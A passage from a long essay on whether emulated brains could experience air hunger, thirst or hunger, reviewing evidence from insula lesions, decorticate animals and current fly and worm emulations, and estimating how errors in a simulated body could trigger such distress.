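Before surgery, the patients' air hunger rose by an average of 2.8% of the scale for each mmHg of carbon dioxide, against 11% in ten healthy controls. It rose more slowly in every patient than in any control. The thresholds were similar, at 40.5 mmHg in the two patients who had one and 43.2 in the controls. Based on these averages, a patient would rate air hunger at about 18% of the scale at 47 mmHg, and a healthy person at about 42%.

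Chapman and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain were still passing on the signal at the usual level of carbon dioxide, but that the insula was not processing it properly. Patient 1 had noticed during the first test that his breathing was wrong, but said "it did not bother me at all". He could still detect the change in his breathing, but seems to have lost the unpleasantness that usually comes with it. This resembles pain asymbolia, a rare condition, sometimes caused by damage to the insula, in which people recognise pain but do not mind it.

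After surgery, Patient 2's sensitivity returned to the normal range. Patient 3's fell even further, and the breathlessness she had felt at rest before the operation "completely disappeared". Patient 1, who had been so untroubled before, could not tolerate the restricted breathing at all.

Patient 2's recovery is some evidence against the idea that air hunger needs the left insula, since the surgeons had removed most of it. Chapman and colleagues think the right insula took over during the nine months between the tests. But scans also suggested that some of the left insula had survived and was no longer under pressure from the tumour. Patient 3 showed no such recovery between her tests, which were seven months apart.

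The study has limits besides its size. The controls were 25 years old on average and the patients 41. When Chapman and colleagues kept only the three controls closest to the patients in build, the difference grew, but those controls were still much younger. All three patients took epilepsy drugs, which may dull feelings. Their tumours reached beyond the insula, and the study had no comparison group with tumours elsewhere in the brain. The patients rated air hunger on a single scale, so the evidence that they had lost its unpleasantness in particular comes from what they happened to say.

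The amygdala is evidently not needed for suffocation to be terrifying. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and his colleagues gave a breath of 35% carbon dioxide to three people who had lost the amygdala on both sides, and all three panicked, compared with three of 12 healthy people. Damage to the amygdala might nonetheless explain why patient 1 was the least troubled. Chapman and colleagues cite reports that carbon dioxide caused no breathlessness in patients whose seizures had spread to the amygdala, or when doctors stimulated it electrically. But a seizure there might interfere with other regions that are needed.

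Chapman and colleagues conclude that a working insula is needed to register the unpleasantness of breathlessness. Their results support a weaker claim, that disease in and around one insula can greatly reduce air hunger.

### Strokes, and the loss of both insulas

An earlier study seemed to show something similar. In 2008, Schön, von Leupoldt and others compared four people who had had a stroke in the right insula with healthy controls while both groups breathed against a resistance. They reported that the stroke patients found the breathing less intense and less unpleasant.

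Adams, Lansing and colleagues disputed this in a reply the next year. The comparison used the change in each person's rating from rest to resistance, and the patients already felt breathless at rest. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a healthy person goes from 5 to 50 and a patient from 25 to 50. The healthy person's rating rises by 45 points and the patient's by only 25, but both feel equally bad while breathing against the resistance. Chapman and colleagues accept the criticism and call the original conclusion unconvincing. They point out that their patients reported no air hunger at normal carbon dioxide, so the objection does not apply to their results.

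People who have lost both insulas are more informative than people who have lost one, who still have the other. In 2013 Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a man whose insulas had been completely destroyed by herpes encephalitis, a viral brain infection. He still felt pain and pleasure, and he reported hunger, thirst and the need to urinate and acted on them. Feinstein and others later tested a second man, who had extensive damage to both insulas, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala. He still found pain unpleasant.

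These two cases are strong evidence that hunger, thirst and the unpleasantness of pain can survive without a normal insula. They are weaker evidence about how intense those feelings are, especially in the first man, because nobody compared his hunger and thirst with the state of his blood. Neither patient took the kind of air hunger test that Chapman and colleagues used. Air hunger may depend on the insula more than thirst does. Alternatively, the insula may adjust the strength of all these feelings, and a tumour that disrupts it may do more harm in the short run than a complete loss that the rest of the brain has had years to adapt to.

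Both men also kept a great deal of cortex. Their cases are evidence that bodily feelings can arise outside the insula, but they don't show whether such feelings need some cortex.

### The brainstem account

Damasio and his colleagues conclude from the man without insulas that basic feelings arise first in the brainstem, where nuclei receive signals from the whole body. They think the cortex then represents these feelings again, which connects them to memory, planning and imagination. On this view, someone without a cortex might feel thirsty without being able to think about thirst.

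The neuroscientist Björn Merker gives the upper brainstem a similar role for a different reason. To choose one action, an animal has to combine information about what it needs, what is around it and what it can do. Merker argues that circuits in the midbrain and hypothalamus do this, and that a basic form of consciousness arises there. Jaak Panksepp relied on electrical stimulation of sites deep in animals' brains. Stimulating certain sites produces behaviour that looks like fear, rage or eager searching, and animals will work to start or stop the stimulation. Much of this emotional behaviour survives removal of the cortex.

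Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who builds on both of them, ties feeling directly to homeostasis. In his view, a need becomes a feeling when it has to compete with other needs for control of behaviour, and the feeling is good or bad depending on whether the body is moving towards or away from the state it should be in. Colasanti and Critchley make a related proposal in *Primordial emotions, neural substrates, and sentience*, based partly on evidence from air hunger. They suggest that sentience may link the signal that something in the body has gone wrong to the intention to act on it.

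Solms also points out that very small injuries in the upper brainstem can cause coma, whereas people can lose large areas of cortex and stay conscious. This is good evidence that consciousness depends on the brainstem, but much weaker evidence that the brainstem is conscious by itself, because it could instead enable other parts of the brain to produce consciousness.

Denton's position is in between. He thought old, deep parts of the brain were central to primordial emotions, but his scans led him to include the cingulate cortex and the insula.

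### The cortical account

Craig traced a pathway that carries signals about the body's condition through the thalamus to the back of the insula. As the signals move forward, the insula combines them with more and more information about the person's surroundings, emotions and goals. Craig argued that the feeling arises at the front of the insula and that the cingulate cortex supplies the motivation to act. The direct part of this pathway is well developed in humans and other primates but rudimentary or absent in other mammals, so he doubted that a rat could feel its body the way a person does.

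Joseph LeDoux reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the insula. He thinks deep brain circuits detect threats and needs and control the responses to them, but a conscious feeling requires the cortex to represent what is happening. On his view, an active survival circuit in a rat fleeing a cat is not enough to show that the rat feels afraid.

The man without insulas is a serious problem for the strongest form of Craig's account. His case is consistent with LeDoux's account, because he had plenty of other cortex, including much of the frontal lobes.

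The two sides mostly agree about which circuits make an animal drink. They disagree about whether a state that drives behaviour, and that the animal tries to escape, can be felt without a cortex to represent it. People who can describe their feelings always have a cortex, so their reports can't show whether feeling requires one. The remaining evidence is the behaviour of those with little or no cortex.

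### Children born without most of the cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives, along with varying amounts of the thalamus and small remnants of cortex. Some of these children live for years.

Merker spent a week with five families whose affected children were between ten months and five years old. The children were awake and alert, smiled and laughed, fussed when displeased, and preferred some people and toys to others. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues described four children aged 5 to 17 with almost no cortex, who could tell familiar people from strangers and had favourite music. Doctors had expected such children to be in a vegetative state, with no awareness.

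Newborns with hydranencephaly often suck and swallow so normally that nobody suspects a problem at first, though many later need a feeding tube. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner found that newborns without a working cortex made much the same faces as other babies when given sweet, sour or bitter tastes.

This evidence shows that much of the behaviour we associate with feeling does not need a cortex. Whether the children feel hungry is harder to establish. A baby can suck by reflex, and grimacing at a bitter taste is a response to the taste rather than to a lack of food. Neither Merker nor Shewmon compared the children's fussing with the saltiness of their blood or the time since their last feed. Parents know their children well but may also read too much into a smile. Still, the cortex that survived seems too small and abnormal to explain such varied behaviour, and many of the children had little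 or no vision even when some visual cortex remained.

### Animals without a cortex

Experiments on rats give more specific evidence about eating and drinking. When researchers remove the cortex of adult rats, the animals at first refuse food and water. With care, they recover, feed themselves and maintain their weight, although they handle food clumsily.

Animals lose much more if the cut is lower. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren separated the brainstem of rats from everything above it, including the hypothalamus. These rats swallowed sweet liquid put in their mouths, rejected bitter liquid and stopped swallowing when they were full, but they never looked for food and would have starved without tube feeding. In a later experiment by Grill and Richard Miselis, such rats did not drink more when researchers made their blood saltier, which fits with the salt sensors being in the forebrain, above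 the cut.

A rat therefore needs its hypothalamus and nearby forebrain to respond to thirst, but not its cortex. Air hunger may need even less of the brain. The chemoreceptors and the source of the breathing command are in or below the midbrain, and the cat recordings suggest that some midbrain neurons receive a copy of that command.

The newest animals of this kind are mice that Konstantin Kaganovsky, Sergiu Pașca and their colleagues at Stanford reported in September 2026. To make room to grow human brain tissue, the researchers deleted a gene in mouse embryos that controls the formation of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region needed for memory (Cottier, *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds*). The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume.

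The mice that received no human tissue are more relevant here than those that did. *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* (Starr, 2026) reports that the researchers raised some "apallial" mice to adulthood without a graft. In NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), Pașca says that these mice moved well but did poorly on memory tasks, and that nobody watching them would guess how much of the brain was missing. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) adds that they pulled away from heat and touch much as normal mice did.

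The mice survived to adulthood, so they ate and drank enough to live. But the researchers gave them extra food, weaned them late and culled most littermates with an intact cortex to keep those littermates from competing with them for resources. The mice may have had trouble feeding, or the researchers may have been cautious. Neither Lavazza nor the news reports say how much the mice ate or drank, or whether they drank more when they needed water, so the rat experiments are still the better evidence on thirst and hunger.

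It is also unclear how much cortex the mice had left. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) reports that they lost almost all of it, whereas Lavazza writes that they lost "large parts". The deeper regions survived, as the organoid researcher Simon Schäfer notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*. If the remaining cortex included the insula, the mice would be a poor test of Craig's account, though a fair test of whether a mouse can manage with very little cortex.

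Lavazza warns against assuming that apallial mice, which lack most of their cortex, cannot suffer, because deeper structures may contribute to conscious pain. The withdrawal tests do not resolve this, since an animal can pull its paw away by reflex. A better test would be whether apallial mice learn to press a lever to stop stimulation of their thirst neurons, as other mice do. If they did, supporters of the cortical account would have to explain why these mice work to end a state they do not feel.

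The rule for stopping the Stanford experiment seems to treat the cortex as especially important. NPR reports that the researchers ended it when the human cells were about six months old, before the cells could form a connection that researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Stopping then makes sense as a precaution against awareness in the human tissue. But if the brainstem account is right, the mice could feel hunger and thirst before they received any human tissue.

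### Emulating only part of a brain

A team that cannot yet emulate a whole brain, or does not need to, might emulate only parts of one. If an emulation can feel at all, the two accounts differ on which partial emulations could be distressed.

| Parts included | Brainstem account | Cortical account |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex alone | No basic feelings of need | Distress possible if the cortex receives the right signals |
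| Brainstem and hypothalamus | Distress possible | Drives and reflexes without feeling |
| Both | Distress possible | Distress possible |

A cortex simulated on its own would have no chemoreceptors and no command to breathe. Someone would have to supply the signals that normally reach it through the thalamus, and could mistakenly include one that signals a lack of air. The cortex might also produce such a signal itself. Some people with epilepsy that starts in the insula feel throat tightening or strangulation at the beginning of a seizure, although nothing is blocking their airway. These people have a working brainstem, so their seizures do not show that a cortex could produce the feeling on its own.

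The brainstem and hypothalamus together contain most of the circuits that detect a lack of air, water or food and make an animal respond. If the brainstem account is right, leaving the cortex out of an emulation would not prevent distress. The emulation could not describe what it felt and would be much less able to learn how to end it, so the distress would be harder to notice. If the cortical account is right, the same emulation would gasp and search for water without feeling anything.

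The evidence from people and animals does not rule out either account, but it counts strongly against the insula being the only source of these feelings. A cautious team should therefore not assume that leaving out the cortex, let alone just the insula, would prevent them. The deep structures included in an emulation also matter. An emulated brainstem without a hypothalamus would lack the main sensors for thirst and the AgRP neurons, but it could still have nearly everything needed to generate the urge to breathe.

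## What kind of body do emulated brains have today?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fruit fly looking for food. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of virtual banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and begins to eat. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly, but its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly, as joining a brain model, a vision model and a body model that other researchers had already published.

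### Eon's fly

The emulated fly brain is a network of about 140,000 simple model neurons with roughly 50 million connections. Its wiring comes from a connectome, a map of neurons and synapses that researchers traced in electron-microscope images of a fly's brain. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates forces and contact. The simulated body has limbs and weight but no blood or gut.

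The engineers chose by hand which events in the virtual world activate which sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The vision model also feeds into the brain, but Eon calls this input somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain, and Eon uses only a few of them. Two types steer, one sets the forward speed and others start grooming. Eon uses the motor neuron MN9, which lifts the fly's proboscis (its extendable mouthpart), to represent feeding. Controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these signals into leg movements.

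The computer runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, then the body for 15 milliseconds, and passes the new sensations back to the brain. Eon notes that this may be too slow for some behaviours. It would be fast enough to simulate blood chemistry, since air hunger in people takes most of a minute to respond to a change in carbon dioxide.

Eon compares its few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which predict much of where the car will go without a model of the engine. But the company acknowledges that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing", and it lists hunger and satiety among the things that change how a real fly responds. Eon describes no mechanism that tracks what the simulated fly has eaten, so the fly cannot become full.

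### A neuron with no input

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the brain model that Eon used. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which works rather like a leaking bucket. Input from other neurons raises its voltage, the voltage drains back towards a resting level of −52 mV, and the neuron fires if it gets up to −45 mV. If v is the voltage in mV, g the input and t the time in milliseconds, then

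dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20.

Each excitatory synapse that delivers a spike adds 0.275 mV to g, which fades within a few milliseconds. By these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. With no input at all, g is zero and

v(t) = −52 + (v(0) + 52) × e^(−t/20).

A neuron that starts 5 mV above its resting level falls to within 0.04 mV of that level in a tenth of a second and stays near that level. As a result, no neuron in the model fires until someone stimulates part of the network.

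Many neurons in a living brain fire all the time, and circuits that work by inhibition depend on this. A fly neuron called Phantom inhibits another called Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that helps to extend the proboscis. Activating Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, probably because it reduces Scapula's firing. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. AgRP neurons also work largely by inhibition. In a mouse brain simulated the same way, they could fire at full rate without effect until something else excited their targets.

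The model also leaves out neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons release as slow, far-reaching signals) and any internal state. In real flies, hunger adjusts the neurons that taste sugar, and thirst adjusts those that taste water. The person running the model sets how fast these neurons fire.

Feeding behaviour in these simulations reveals little about thirst. When Shiu and colleagues activated the water-tasting neurons, MN9 fired, as it would in a thirsty fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the same neuron settings with a newer map from a different fly, and MN9 did not fire. Only the first simulated fly behaved as if it were thirsty, although neither contained any measure of water.

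The model is still good for what it was built to do. Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of its predictions against experiments, and 91% were right. Most of the 164 concerned short paths from taste or touch to movement, which depend less on the state of the body than hunger or thirst does.

A network that starts silent may keep firing after a stimulus ends. In the newer map, Minnick and colleagues found a self-sustaining loop in the smell system. None of the Kenyon cells (neurons that store memories of smells) fired before any stimulus, but 67% of them kept firing after a weak input ended. This is probably because the model treats some electrical connections as strong chemical ones. The fault is in the smell system, but it shows that a signal can persist in a model after its cause has gone, even with nothing wrong in the simulated body.

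### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a fly's body the wrong nervous system, a network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and no legs. Sensory signals from the fly's body went into the worm's network, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons went into an artificial neural network that controlled the fly's legs. The researchers trained this second network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The combined model walked very much like a real fly, but the researchers call it "biologically meaningless".

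It is easy to see why this works. Let x be the activity of the simulated nervous system and D the trained program that turns it into movement. The movement is then

m = D(x).

Training adjusts D, which turns the network's activity x into movement m, until the movement looks right. Training does not correct x, and a flexible enough D can produce the same movement from many different kinds of activity. Lifelike walking is therefore no evidence that the network's activity resembles a fly's.

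Reviewers at the journal eLife judged the evidence for this basic point solid but wanted more extensive analyses. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that a random network might also produce walking if it were connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its own. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agrees that its fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

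Untrained rules can mislead in the same way. Minnick and colleagues put their network in NeuroMechFly without training anything, and the fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18% when they shuffled the wiring. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and traced the success to a hand-written rule that turned the body towards the stronger smell. The network supplied only one number, which set how strongly the rule acted and in which direction. With that number fixed, the shuffled network reached 22.9 of the 32 sources and the intact one 23.5, so the original gap is not strong evidence that the real wiring was finding the sources. Minnick and colleagues had cautioned that they had not shown that the connectome computed the turn.

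Tests of walking and smelling also don't measure air hunger, thirst or hunger. These simulated bodies have no chemistry for either behavior to depend on, so a simulated fly with a badly wrong thirst circuit could pass all of these tests.

### The new fly maps

Eon's fly has a brain but no nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) maps both in one female fly and identifies which muscles and organs many of the neurons serve. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurons that control a body part usually get their strongest input from sensors in the same part. One group of neurons probably handles threats. It includes hormone-releasing cells and may mobilize stored energy for an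 escape.

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a similar map of a male fly. Its release prompted many online stunts in September 2026 in which simulated flies played video games and traded cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how people had made these stunts and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

The new maps include some of the wiring between the nervous system and the organs, but nobody has simulated the organs. Minnick and colleagues' fly gets input from smells and the sight of approaching objects. Muñoz Arias, who ran both the female and the male map, gave his flies many more senses, including taste, touch, vision and sensing of leg position and load. None of these flies has a sense that measures oxygen, carbon dioxide, water or stored energy.

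His model does keep a ledger of the energy that each simulated muscle or motor takes in, stores, loses and passes to the body, and he writes that the supply "plays the role of metabolism". But the ledger is a check on the physics, and no sensor sends its values to the brain. The model can therefore calculate how much energy flying uses, but this cannot make the fly hungry.

Even with a hunger signal, this fly would have trouble feeding. It extended its proboscis when sugar touched its mouthparts, but not when sugar touched its feet, which also triggers the response in living flies. It also could not stand up or walk on six legs without an added controller.

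### Worms, fish and mice

The most complete worm model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as 136 detailed neurons joined to a soft body with 96 muscles, which swims in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical. It simulates the resistance of the surrounding water but not the worm's internal water balance. When they wrote in 2025, the older OpenWorm project sent signals from the neurons to the body but not yet from the body to the neurons. Neither model has the long period of inactivity that follows a full meal in real worms. At that time, no worm model included neuropeptides, although the worm's genes encode more than 300 of them.

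Researchers have models of the larval zebrafish that follow moving scenery as the real fish does, and *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) cites work on brain-wide activity in a virtual zebrafish. These models cover vision and swimming but not internal chemistry. Breathing may be simpler to model in a fish this young, because it takes in oxygen through its skin until it is about 15 days old.

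Mouse models are much further from being emulations. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. It contains no hypothalamus or brainstem, so it lacks the main circuits for air hunger, thirst and hunger. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A whole mouse brain would include the AgRP neurons, the thirst sensors and the source of the breathing command, so the signals they received from the body model would begin to matter.

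### Software that simulates the rest of the body

Physiologists have simulated the chemistry of the body for decades, but without an emulated brain. In 1972 Arthur Guyton and his colleagues published a model of the circulation that included the kidneys, several hormones and an equation for thirst that set how much the simulated person drank. Its descendant HumMod, from the University of Mississippi Medical Center, has about 5,000 variables. BioGears and Pulse are free programs that simulate a patient for medical training. A user can block the patient's airway or cause heavy bleeding, and the program calculates the effects on blood gases, fluids and metabolism.

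These programs mostly replace the nervous system with formulas, and none of them simulates individual neurons. For example, a formula sets how hard the patient breathes based on the carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood.

Models of breathing control go back at least to Fred Grodins and his colleagues in 1954. The basic loop needs only two equations. Let C be the carbon dioxide the body produces and V the fresh air that reaches the air sacs of the lungs, both in litres a minute. Once the levels have settled, the carbon dioxide pressure P, in mmHg, is

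P = 863 × C/V.

The brainstem closes the loop by increasing breathing as P rises. With round numbers chosen for illustration,

V = 2 × (P − 38).

A resting person produces about 0.2 litres of carbon dioxide a minute. At that rate, both equations hold when ventilation (V) is 4.3 litres a minute and carbon dioxide pressure (P) is 40 mmHg. If production doubles, V rises to 8.2 and P rises only to 42. If a program held V at 4.3 while production doubled, P would climb to about 80, far beyond what volunteers can tolerate.

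More recent models replace the second equation with neurons. In 2014 Yaroslav Molkov and his colleagues connected a model of the brainstem's breathing network to simulated lungs, which sent back carbon dioxide and lung-stretch signals, the two main inputs to air hunger. In 2017 Casey Diekman, Peter Thomas and Christopher Wilson connected a model of a rhythm-generating neuron to simulated lungs and blood oxygen. Their loop could settle into either normal breathing or fast, ineffective breathing with too little oxygen, so closing the loop does not guarantee that a simulated body will stay healthy.

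Nobody appears to have linked any of this software to a brain model built from a connectome. One obstacle is that the physiology programs simulate people, whereas the usable connectomes come from worms and flies. A fly gets air to its tissues through branching tubes instead of lungs, so a human breathing model would be of little use for simulating its body.

| System | Nervous system | Breathing | Water balance | Energy |
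|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems' fly | Brain, about 140,000 neurons | No | No | No |
| Minnick and colleagues' fly | Brain and nerve cord | No | No | No |
| Muñoz Arias's flies | Brain and nerve cord | No | No | Counted, but not sensed |
| Digital sphinx | Worm, about 300 neurons | No | No | No |
| BAAIWorm | Worm, 136 neurons | No | No | No |
| Molkov's breathing model | Small brainstem network | Yes | No | No |
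| BioGears and Pulse | Formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How accurate does the body need to be?

Researchers disagree about how closely a simulated body must match the original, and they have argued mostly about function and personal identity. Zanichelli and colleagues present both sides. Those who want an accurate body point out that animals and people lose abilities when cut off from sensation or movement, and that learned skills fit a body with limbs of a certain length and weight. Hormones and other chemicals also constantly affect mood and drives, so copying a person's temperament may require copying their chemistry.

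The other side holds that memories and personality are in the brain, and that hormones and moods come and go. People remain themselves after losing limbs or having organs or the sensory part of the ear replaced. The brain also contains orderly maps of the body, which are a natural place to connect an artificial body. On this view, a simple body is enough if it lets the brain act and sense the results, and if the brain can adapt to it.

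The argument from lost and replaced organs is convincing about identity, but it does not show that a brain can do without normal readings from inside the body. A person with a transplanted heart or kidney still has near-normal levels of carbon dioxide and salt in the blood, and would soon die without them. Adaptation is also limited, since people's breathing adjusted little even over five days of raised carbon dioxide.

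Muñoz Arias's experiments suggest that a crude simulated body is good enough for some functions but not others. He replaced the fly's simulated muscles with various motors and springs. A reflex that resists a push on the leg still worked in 39 of 40 set-ups, but walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 mm a second. No one has run a comparable test on thirst or breathing.

Zanichelli and colleagues hope that better simulation tools will let experiments settle the dispute. They name OpenSim and MuJoCo, which simulate muscles, joints and contact. Experiments with these tools could test whether a learned movement still works in a different body, but not whether a brain needs normal blood chemistry.

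Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, take a position between the two. They argue that an emulated person would still need a body, though not necessarily a human one, because the parts of the brain that sense and move the body are so entangled with those that think. Yet they write that an emulation "no longer requires oxygen and nutrients". This is true of the computer, which runs regardless of what the simulated blood contains, but the copied chemoreceptors would still respond to the carbon dioxide value that the program gave them.

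## Which faults in a simulated body could set off these alarms?

No one has observed a faulty simulated body causing distress, so any list of dangerous faults must be inferred from the physiology of living people and animals whose brains received wrong or missing signals about the body. In an emulation, "air hunger" and "thirst" can only mean the brain activity that accompanies those feelings in a living animal, which leaves open whether the emulation would feel anything.

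### Signals stuck at zero

The obvious way to spare an emulation from hunger is to leave out the signals that cause it. In *To WBE or Not To WBE*, Wolven, a science-fiction writer, describes this as the view of emulation enthusiasts. Plenty of people live without sight or hearing, so a developer can remove a bodily signal and see what happens. A virtual person without a body might even be better off without a sense of hunger. (Wolven doubts that it would be so easy.)

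This assumption that a missing signal means a missing feeling holds only for signals that excite an alarm circuit. Removing a signal that normally suppresses the circuit sets off the alarm. Leptin, for example, suppresses the hunger circuits, and people born without it are as hungry as if they were starving, however much fat they carry.

A program also cannot leave such a number blank. If a copied neuron has leptin receptors, its equation needs a leptin level, and a level that nobody sets will often be zero. The simulated neuron will treat that zero as a real leptin level, and in a living brain the level is near zero only when something is badly wrong.

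| Reading left at zero | Nearest condition in a living body | Likely alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Extreme overbreathing | None |
| Oxygen | Suffocation | Air hunger |
| Lung stretch | A breath hold | Air hunger, if the command to breathe is strong enough |
| Blood salt | Extreme dilution of the blood | None from thirst |
| Leptin | Starvation | Hunger |

A developer who left all five readings at zero would put the simulated body in a state no animal has ever been in. Its brain would probably be very hungry and not at all thirsty. Its air hunger is harder to predict, because low oxygen strengthens the command to breathe and low carbon dioxide weakens it. *Effects of acetazolamide on control of breathing in sleep apnea patients* (Schmickl, Landry and colleagues, 2021) reports that people with sleep apnea stopped breathing when their carbon dioxide fell to an average of 33.5 mmHg,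 which is far above zero.

### A missing relief signal

A body model could simulate blood chemistry correctly and still leave out the stretching of the lungs. The standard equation for carbon dioxide uses the litres of fresh air that reach the lungs each minute, not individual breaths, so a program built on it has no changing lung volume for a stretch receptor to detect.

The closest parallel is cutting the vagus nerves, which carry the stretch signal. In Eldridge and Chen's cats, the ventilator silenced certain midbrain neurons, but they fired continuously after the nerves were cut. Lung transplant surgery does something similar in people. *Fan Therapy for Dyspnea in Lung Transplant Recipients* suggests that losing the stretch signal may help explain why 63% of 184 recipients had dyspnea in intensive care. In another study, about half of 96 ventilated patients had it. But transplant recipients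 have also just had major chest surgery, so the difference may have little to do with the nerves.

Blocking the whole vagus nerve can make people more comfortable. Noble and Widdicombe held their breath about twice as long after a block that included the vagus nerves. *The pulmonary effects of intravenous adenosine in asthmatic subjects* cites studies in which a vagal block reduced but did not end breathlessness in patients. The article suggests that this breathlessness may come from C fibres, thin nerve fibres in the lungs that respond to irritation. If the vagus nerves carry both signals that cause discomfort and signals that relieve it, a body model with no lung signals might be less unpleasant than one that simulated irritation but not stretch.

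Physiologists don't know how bad it would feel if the lungs stopped moving while carbon dioxide stayed normal. *Air Hunger* combines two studies to map how air hunger depends on both carbon dioxide and the amount of breathing. The map has a gap at 5 litres a minute, because at that level a person cannot breathe out carbon dioxide fast enough to keep it low. Filling the gap would require a machine that removes the gas from the blood. A program doesn't have this limit, so it could hold carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg for a week while the lungs never moved.

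If a program added water straight to the blood without simulating the mouth and throat, the emulated animal would miss the signals that relieve a living animal's thirst after its first few swallows.

### A wrong constant in the breathing model

The carbon dioxide equation, P = 863 × C/V, can be used to estimate how much harm a single wrong number could do. *The exercise hyperpnoea dilemma* (Welch and Mitchell, 2024) gives 863 as a gas constant (2.785) multiplied by body temperature in kelvin (310). The equation assumes that the levels have settled and that the inhaled air contains no carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide production (C) is 0.2 litres a minute and fresh air (V) is 4.3 litres a minute, the carbon dioxide pressure (P) is 40 mmHg.

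Suppose that the body model delivers 20% too little fresh air. Nobody need have typed in the wrong ventilation for this to happen. Part of each breath only fills the airways, where no gas exchange takes place. Welch and Mitchell set this "dead space" at 20% of each breath in their calculations. If a programmer set it at 36%, the useful part of each breath would fall from 80% to 64%, which is a fifth less. V would then be 3.44, and

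P = 863 × 0.2/3.44 = 50 mmHg.

If the simulated brain cannot increase its breathing, the average air hunger formula puts a carbon dioxide pressure of 50 mmHg at 11 × (50 − 43), or 77% of the way to intolerable. The same error would take someone with a threshold of 38 mmHg and a steep response past their limit, but someone with a threshold of 48 mmHg and a shallow response would rate it at only 14%.

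The true average could be higher than 77%. Chapman and colleagues note that most healthy people already rate air hunger near the top of the scale at 49 mmHg. The lungs would also move less than usual, so they would provide less relief. Anxiety may add to the air hunger. *Dyspnea*, a medical textbook chapter, describes a loop in which air hunger causes anxiety, which strengthens the drive to breathe and causes more air hunger.

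The result is very different if the brain can breathe freely. Suppose that it commands 2 litres a minute for every mmHg above 38, and that the faulty lungs deliver 80% of what it commands. Then

P = 863 × 0.2/(0.8 × 2 × (P − 38)).

This holds when P is about 40.6. The brain commands 5.3 litres a minute but gets 4.2, and carbon dioxide rises by only half a mmHg. If the response were half as steep, the rise would still be only about 1 mmHg. The average response in Schmickl and colleagues' data was 2.1 litres a minute per mmHg. Welch and Mitchell get a similar result for exercise. A 25% shortfall in the extra breathing would raise carbon dioxide by 13 mmHg if the brain did not respond to the gas, but by only about 2 if it did.

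So the wrong constant matters much less than a break in the loop. The brain can correct the error only if its command moves the lungs, the lungs change the carbon dioxide level, and the new level reaches the chemoreceptors. The next table uses the same equations to compare faults at different points in the loop. The last column uses the lower ratings that people give when they can breathe freely.

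| Fault | Carbon dioxide the brain receives (mmHg) | Breathing the brain commands (litres a minute) | Air hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little air, breathing fixed | 50 | No effect on the lungs | About 77% |
| Too little air, breathing free | 40.6 | 5.3 | None |
| Sensor reads 10 too high, breathing free | 41 | 5.6 | None |
| Sensor stuck at 50, breathing free | 50 | 24 | About 14% |

When the sensor reads 10 too high, the brain overbreathes until the true level is about 31 and the reading is almost normal. The simulated blood is abnormal, but the brain should be comfortable. When the sensor is stuck, the brain breathes more than five times as hard as at rest, but the reading never changes. Lung movement keeps its air hunger low, although that much breathing would also produce a sense of effort.

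Some errors are too large for changes in breathing to correct completely. Outdoor air is about 0.04% carbon dioxide. If a program expects a fraction and someone enters 0.04, the simulated air contains 4%, which adds about 28 mmHg to the carbon dioxide in the lungs if breathing stays at its resting level. P would then be about 68, well beyond what volunteers can stand. When the brain is free to adjust breathing, P settles near 44, but only because breathing rises to between two and three times its normal level.

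### A wrong salt level

An even smaller error could trigger thirst. Doctors often estimate blood osmolality by doubling the sodium concentration and adding those of glucose and urea, all in mmol/L. With sodium at 138, glucose at 5 and urea at 4, the estimate is 285, which is the average thirst threshold.

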